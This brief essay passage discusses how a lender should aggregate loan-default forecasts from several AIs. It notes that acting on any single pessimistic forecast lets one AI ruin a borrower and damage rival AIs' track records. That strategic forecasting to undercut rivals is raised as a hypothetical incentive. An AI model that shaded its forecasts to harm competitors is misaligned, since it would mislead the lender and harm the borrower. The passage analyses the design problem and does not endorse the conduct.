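A lender who consults several AIs faces the same choice. If the lender calls in a loan whenever any one of them forecasts default, each AI can ruin both the borrower and the records of rivals that forecast repayment. Acting on the most favourable forecast removes that power, as it does in Hudson's competition between AIs, but leaves the lender exposed if that forecast is wrong.
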